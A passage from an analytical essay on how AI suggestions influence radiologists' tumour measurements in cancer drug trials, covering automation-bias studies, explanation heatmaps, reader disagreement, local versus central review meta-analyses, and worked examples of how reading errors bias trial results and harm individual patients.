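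A locked read can still reflect what the radiologist has learned from the software on other patients. After months of comparing her outlines with the software's, she may start to draw tumour edges the same way. A trial could check for this by comparing her early locked reads with later ones.

Comparing each clinician's decisions before and after seeing the AI's result also shows whether the AI is helping. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The review describes an experiment in which 20 people each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their recommendations about biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards.

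Those averages would be the same whether almost nobody changed an answer or many people did and the gains and losses cancelled out. If a trial recorded only the final answers, researchers could not tell which had happened.

It would be harder to count right and wrong changes in a RECIST trial, because no test can establish the true sum of diameters. Investigators could still ask independent experts to measure a sample of the scans on which readers changed their answers, without telling the experts which answer came first. Recording both answers would at least narrow the search from thousands of reads to the few where the AI may have changed the result.

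### Heatmaps and highlighted areas

Showing readers the basis for a suggestion might help them tell good advice from bad. In Milan's third session, the AI's suggestions came with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a neural network's output. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 cases (17.8%) when the AI came first and 31 of 180 (17.2%) when it came second. Both rates were about half what they had been without heatmaps.

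The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI came first. On the mammograms with unaltered suggestions, the group's accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps and 86.2% in the first, unaided session.

However, the heatmap session always came last. By then, the radiologists had seen every mammogram at least twice and had spent a session with software that gave altered advice in nearly a third of cases. They could have become more familiar with the images or more wary of the AI. The month between sessions made individual mammograms harder to remember, but the radiologists could easily have remembered that the software was unreliable. The team could have separated these effects from the effect of the heatmaps if half of the radiologists had used heatmaps in the second session and half in the third.

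The benefit is also smaller in the team's statistical model than in the raw counts. After adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56 when the AI came first and 0.61 when it came second. Applying these odds ratios to the original rates gives about 24% in both cases, a reduction of roughly a third.

The artificial errors may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. The researchers altered the suggested category, but the heatmaps came from the AI model. If the team left the maps unchanged, a mammogram with its category lowered by one could still have shown a bright patch over a tumour, a sign to the radiologist that something was wrong. When a real system underrates a tumour, its heatmap may be just as misleading as its category, because both come from the same network.

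A larger experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2024, gives more reason for caution. *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Applied Radiology, 2024) reports that Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues asked 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, to assess eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some doctors saw the advice with a box around the suspicious area, while others saw it with a typical example of the suggested disease from another patient.

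| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. But doctors who saw a box agreed with the AI more readily and spent less time considering its advice, whether or not it was correct. The researchers call this "simple trust" and measure it by combining how far a doctor agrees with the AI and how quickly.

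The doctors in this experiment opened each X-ray before the advice appeared, but they did not have to record a diagnosis first. They did poorly when the advice was wrong, which suggests that a chance to look first is not enough protection. But the experiment had no unaided group, so it is unknown how many of those X-rays the doctors would have misread without advice.

The *Radiology* experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues does not directly contradict the Milan study. It compared two kinds of explanation and had no group that saw advice alone, whereas the Milan study compared advice with heatmaps to advice without any explanation. Radiologists could trust advice with a box more than advice with an example image, yet still trust it less than advice with no explanation. The explanations also differed in quality. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to resemble the output of a very good system,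 so even wrong advice came with a tidy box around a specific place. Heatmaps are often blurred, and a patch of colour over normal tissue can make a radiologist doubt the suggestion.

*Fool Me Once? (2024)* offers a more general explanation for such mixed results. In its experiment with AI advice on medical images, an explanation helped people when its quality matched that of the advice. An explanation full of errors made people do worse when the AI was right, and one containing correct information led people to accept the wrong advice when the AI was wrong. An explanation therefore protects a reader only if it tends to look wrong when the advice is wrong.

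Tumour outlines sometimes meet that condition. If an outline runs along a blood vessel, the radiologist can see why the measurement is too large, which she could not see from the number alone. If the outline is only slightly too large at a blurred edge, it gives her no reason to doubt the measurement and may make her more willing to accept it.

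## When do shifted reads change trial results or treatment?

A radiologist who follows an AI outline that is slightly too large may record 61 mm instead of 59 mm and declare progression. That could end the patient's treatment without changing the result of a trial with several hundred patients. Keeping reads independent of AI takes radiologists' time, so its value depends on when shifted reads change a trial's conclusion or a patient's care.

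### How much disagreement trials already contain

Trials reach conclusions even when readers disagree a great deal. *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) analysed five trials of immunotherapy or targeted drugs in 1,932 patients with lung cancer, each using two central readers and an adjudicator. Three of the six authors work for Median Technologies, which makes the software the radiologists used. The other three report ties to Median or to Fortrea, a company that runs clinical trials.

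The two readers disagreed about the date of progression for 675 (39.3%) of the 1,718 patients with at least one scan after baseline, including patients for whom only one reader ever reported progression. By the end, the trials counted 719 patients as having progressed, but the two readers had agreed on the date for only 297.

The table shows what led one reader to report progression when the other did not. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of these disputed reports that adjudicators accepted.

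| Reason for reporting progression | Share of disagreements | Accepted by adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| New lesion only | 41.4% | about 68% |
| Sum of diameters only | 33.3% | about 53% |
| Non-target disease only | 11.8% | about 67% |
| More than one of these | 13.4% | about 67% |

Adjudicators accepted 62.5% of disputed progressions overall, but little more than half of those that depended on measurement alone. In 15% of the rejected measurement cases, they noted that a reader had included collapsed lung in the tumour. Software could make the same mistake, since collapsed lung often lies against a tumour.

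Adjudicators accepted 88.4% of disputed progressions that depended on a new lymph node lesion, but only 40.6% of those that depended on a new lung lesion. A program that measures target lesions would not address new lesions, the largest source of disagreement. A program that marks new lung lesions would be used where readers already make many doubtful calls.

About half of the disagreements (49.2%) were about timing, with one reader reporting progression later than the other. Beaumont and colleagues report that 79.8% of these delays lasted a single scan interval, which was six to eight weeks at first and nine to twelve weeks later. That overall figure is inconsistent with their breakdown by cause, where the share is only about 55% each for new lesions and the sum of diameters, and no cause exceeds 79.8%. The typical delay may therefore be longer than the overall figure suggests.

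An earlier analysis of the same kind of data, *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?* (Beaumont and Iannessi, 2023), found that readers disagreed about the date of progression in 41.0% of patients, but about whether progression had occurred at all in only 21.0%. They disagreed about the patient's best response in 28.8%.

The 2026 team ran simulations on a public lung cancer dataset to see how disagreement between readers affects survival curves. They modelled a cautious reader who waits for another scan before declaring progression, or never declares it. The more often readers disagreed, the further the cautious reader's curve moved from the reference curve. The gap narrowed when fewer of the disagreements involved progression that only one reader ever reported.

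Two of the simulated settings gave nearly the same progression-free survival, 362 and 366 days. In one, readers disagreed about 40% of patients, and 70% of those disagreements involved progression that only one reader reported. In the other, the figures were 60% and 50%. Only one reader therefore reported progression in 28% of all patients in the first setting and 30% in the second, which probably explains the similar results. A trial's overall rate of disagreement is therefore a weaker guide to the effect on progression-free survival than the number of progressions that one reader misses or reports wrongly.

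These simulations show how a curve can move, but not whether a drug's measured effect changes. If the curves for the treated and control groups move together, the comparison between them may barely change. The team could not test this on the real trials because they did not know which treatment each patient received. They also treated the adjudicator's choice as the truth, though they acknowledge that survival might have been a better standard.

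### Errors that shrink an effect and errors that create one

An example shows why it matters whether errors affect both groups equally. Suppose that 40% of patients on a new drug and 25% of control patients truly respond, a difference of 15 percentage points. Readers correctly identify 90% of the true responders but mistake 5% of the non-responders for responders.

The observed response rate is the share of true responders whom readers recognise plus the share of non-responders whom they misclassify:

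- treated group: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%
- control group: 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 26.25%

The difference shrinks from 15 points to 12.75. When error rates are the same in both groups, the observed difference is on average the true difference multiplied by (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.85. Equal error rates therefore make an effective drug look weaker, but if the drug does nothing, the observed difference is still zero on average.

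They would still raise the number of patients needed in each group from about 150 to about 210, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Now suppose readers correctly classify only 85% of non-responders in the treated group, while everything else stays the same. The treated group's observed response rate becomes 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 45%, and the difference between groups grows to 18.75 points.

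| Situation | Treated group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Same error rates in both groups | 39% | 26.25% | 12.75 points |
| More false responses in the treated group | 45% | 26.25% | 18.75 points |
| Same unequal errors, but the drug does nothing | 33.75% | 26.25% | 7.5 points |

In the last row, the true response rate is 25% in both groups, and reading errors alone create a difference of 7.5 percentage points. A larger trial would measure this false difference more precisely, making it more likely to be statistically significant.

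The same distinction applies to progression. The comparison between groups may still be valid if readers misjudge progression equally often in both, but it can be biased if they misjudge it more often in one.

Many early trials have no control group, so every false response directly raises the reported response rate. Daniele, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Main factors associated with variability in the assessment of the objective response*, cite a trial of the lung cancer drug mobocertinib in 33 Japanese patients. Doctors at the treating hospitals counted 13 responders (39.4%), and central readers counted 6 (18.2%).

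### What happens when site doctors read the scans

No study seems to have compared a cancer drug's measured effect with and without AI suggestions to the RECIST readers. The closest evidence comes from trials in which local doctors and blinded central readers assessed the same patients. Local doctors often know which drug a patient is taking and may hope it works, which could shift their reads. If that knowledge rarely changes a trial's result, a small shift caused by AI suggestions might not either.

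Daniele and colleagues re-analysed PHEREXA, a trial in which 452 patients with HER2-positive breast cancer received two drugs with or without a third, pertuzumab. Doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient received. Among patients with at least one target lesion, local doctors found a response in 51.7% and central readers in 46.3%. Their agreement on best response was moderate (kappa 0.48).

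The gap between local and central readings was larger in the group taking pertuzumab. Local doctors found responses in 57.9% of that group and central readers in 49.2%, compared with 45.3% and 43.4% in the control group. Pertuzumab appeared to raise the response rate by 12.6 points according to local doctors, but by only 5.8 points according to central readers. This resembles the third row of the table above.

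But with about 180 patients in each group, chance could explain the unequal gap. The overall trial figures that the same team used in earlier work also show a different pattern. Local doctors overestimated response by about the same amount in both groups, so their estimate of pertuzumab's benefit (7.5 points) nearly matched the central readers' estimate (7.6 points). The trial therefore illustrates how bias could arise, but is weaker evidence that it did.

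Each additional target lesion in PHEREXA also raised the odds of disagreement by about 20%. The trial used the original RECIST rules, which allowed ten targets, so this problem should be smaller under RECIST 1.1.

The wider evidence on response rates is mixed. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) found that local doctors overestimated response in trials without a control group. Daniele and colleagues explain that in controlled trials the overestimate was about the same in both groups, so it largely cancelled out. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Zettler of 20 uncontrolled trials behind recent drug approvals, which found no overall difference between local and central readers. Local doctors were more optimistic in 15 of its 31 comparisons and central readers in 14.

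Researchers usually compare hazard ratios for progression-free survival. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means that patients on the drug progress or die at 70% of the rate in the control group, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit. Several teams have pooled trials that reported hazard ratios from both local and central reads.

*Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) included every randomised trial that Roche supported between 2006 and 2020 with both kinds of read available. All the researchers worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) focused on published trials in which doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (Eljilany, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) pooled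 12 trials with 4,915 patients.

| Analysis | Evidence on progression-free survival | How much higher the central hazard ratio was, on average (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 55 comparisons in 46 trials | 4.4% (0.9% to 8.1%) |
| Funada and colleagues | 92 trial reports | about 5% (2% to 10%) |
| Eljilany and colleagues | 12 trials | 8% (1% to 15%) |

All three analyses suggest that local reads make drugs look slightly better. Eljilany and colleagues illustrate what the 8% difference might mean for patients, using a control group with a median progression-free survival of 10 months. A local hazard ratio of 0.70 implies a median of about 14.3 months on the drug, while a central hazard ratio of 0.76 implies about 13.2 months. They consider a difference of about a month unlikely to matter clinically in most settings. They also warn that the difference does not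 necessarily come from bias, because central and local reviews follow different rules about confirming progression and dropping patients from the count.

This average can hide larger differences in individual trials. In 17 of the 55 Roche comparisons, the central hazard ratio was more than 15% higher than the local one. This happened more often in small trials and in those where doctors knew which treatment each patient received.

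### Does every scan need a central read?

Lian and colleagues argue that many trials could do without full central review. It is slow and expensive, and central readers lack information from physical examinations that helps local doctors. In the Roche trials, local and central reads agreed on statistical significance in 40 of 46 comparisons. The central result did not decide what happened in the other six. Regulators approved two drugs based on the local result, although the central result was not significant. Roche did not seek approval in the other four cases, one of which was significant only on central review.

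The team therefore recommends using local reads for the main result. Central review could serve as a second analysis where the risk of bias is high, and could cover only a sample of patients. Pink Sheet's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that the FDA's cancer drug advisory committee also supported easing the requirement to review every patient's scans centrally, but wanted the FDA to keep the power to require full review in some trials.

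A small double-blind trial of regorafenib in stomach and oesophageal cancer also supports the case for less review. According to *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes*, local and central assessments disagreed on only 8 of 147 patients and gave hazard ratios of 0.39 and 0.40.

*Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* examined 237 large trials with progression-free survival as the main result. Central readers assessed that result in 111 trials, 105 trials were double-blind, and 39 trials had both safeguards. Sixty trials, about a quarter, had neither.

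The Roche figures are less reassuring for the 22 comparisons in which local doctors found a significant benefit. Central readers did not confirm 5 of them, and a sponsor that relied on local reads alone would not have known which 5. Roche's history of regulatory submissions can't be used to determine who was right, because the company weighed survival, side effects and the size of the benefit before deciding whether to apply.

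Funada and colleagues also caution that the published comparisons may overstate how well local and central results agree, because sponsors may be less willing to publish two results that conflict. Of 149 trial reports in which both local and central readers had assessed progression-free survival, only 92 gave both results. The team sent 121 emails asking for missing details, received 15 replies and obtained sufficient data from one. The small average difference could also be misleading if local assessments influenced the central readers.

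Stone, Gebski and colleagues explain in *Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* that central review can itself distort results. Suppose a local doctor declares progression at week 16 and the hospital stops scanning the patient, but the central reader sees no progression. The statisticians then count the patient as progression-free until week 16 and leave later weeks out of the analysis. Such patients were probably closer to progression than others still in the trial, so removing many of them makes progression-free survival look longer. It can also bias the comparison between groups if it happens more often in one. Agreement between local and central results is therefore imperfect evidence that either is correct.

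The comparison with AI is also limited because errors by doctors at many hospitals partly cancel out, whereas a flaw in one program can recur at all of them. None of these analyses could address this, and a 5% average difference between local and central reads is little guide to how large such a shared error might be.

### How blinded readers can favour one treatment

Hiding the treatment from readers prevents them from favouring a drug because they hope it works, but it doesn't hide the drug's effects on the scan. If one treatment produces an appearance that the software misreads, the software will make more errors in that treatment group, even without treatment information. A blinded reader who accepts its suggestions will repeat those errors.

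Immunotherapy can inflame the lungs, and inflamed patches can look like new tumours. Beaumont and colleagues suggest this is one reason new lesions cause so many disagreements in lung cancer. Suppose such patches appear in 15% of patients on immunotherapy and 3% of those on chemotherapy, and software marks half of these patients as having a new tumour. If readers accept 34% of these false marks, the trial records false progression in about 2.6% of the immunotherapy group (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.34) and 0.5% of the chemotherapy group. With 500 patients in each group, that is about 13 compared with 3.

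Here the error biases the result against the new drug. Bone metastases can cause a similar error, because they sometimes become denser and easier to see on CT as they heal. A program could mark a healing metastasis as a new lesion, and the more effective treatment would then have more false progressions.

Software can also err in the drug's favour. If a drug makes the outer part of a tumour fainter without shrinking it, a program may outline only the bright centre and report shrinkage in patients whose tumours had not changed in size. Readers influenced by the program could then correctly identify 85% of non-responders in the treated group but 95% in the control group, as in the worked example, even without knowing which group each patient was in.

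Radiologists working without AI can also misread these appearances. But two radiologists working alone may disagree about a patch in the lung and bring in an adjudicator, and they are less likely to disagree if both see the same AI suggestion. The risk also depends on whether the developers trained the software on scans from patients who took similar drugs. A program that performed well on scans from chemotherapy trials may misread lung changes caused by immunotherapy.

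A trial that stores each reader's answer before and after the AI suggestion can check, after unblinding, whether readers shifted towards response more often in one group. If they changed 4% of categories towards response in the treated group and 1% in the control group, the imbalance would deserve investigation. It would not prove bias, because a drug that works produces more real responses for readers to notice. Independent experts would have to check whether a sample of the changed reads in each group was correct.

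Excluding the AI's own score from the result limited the damage from deliberately useless models, but it would not help here because the suggestion would already have changed the radiologist's read.

### What an error means for one patient

A trial estimates an average, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If software leads readers to declare progression too early in ten patients and too late in ten others, spread evenly between the treatment groups, the estimated benefit of the drug may hardly change. But the errors do not offset each other for the patients, because ten may have stopped a drug that was helping them and the other ten may have stayed on one that had failed.

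Beaumont and Iannessi write that patients with progressive disease must leave the study and stop the treatment, as is usual in trials. The local read usually triggers this, so an error in it can affect both the trial's result and the patient's care. A central read made after treatment has ended can change only the trial's result.

False progression is often harder to correct than missed progression. If a reader overlooks growth, the next scan, some weeks later, will probably show a larger tumour. If a reader wrongly declares progression and the patient stops the drug, later scans can no longer show how long the drug would have kept working. The patient may also have started another treatment, with its own side effects.

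The risk of a false call also builds up with every scan. Suppose a drug is holding a patient's cancer stable, and each scan carries a 2% chance that the reader will wrongly declare progression. Over six scans, the chance of at least one false call is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Patients who do well on a drug have the most scans, so they have the most chances to be taken off it by mistake.

Repeated scans make missed progressions less common if the errors at each scan are independent. If a reader misses 30% of real progressions at each scan, only 9% remain undetected after two scans and fewer than 3% after three. Software can weaken this safeguard by making the same mistake each time. If it keeps leaving out the same part of a growing tumour, and the radiologist keeps accepting the outline, they can miss the progression at the second scan for the same reason as at the first.

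The harm a mistake does depends on the patient's other treatment options. A patient with no good alternative loses a great deal by stopping an effective drug, but may lose little by waiting six weeks to see whether a doubtful lesion grows. For a patient whose cancer is spreading quickly and who could switch to a better treatment, that delay may matter more than the risk of stopping too soon. RECIST and software that follows it apply the same 20% threshold to both patients.
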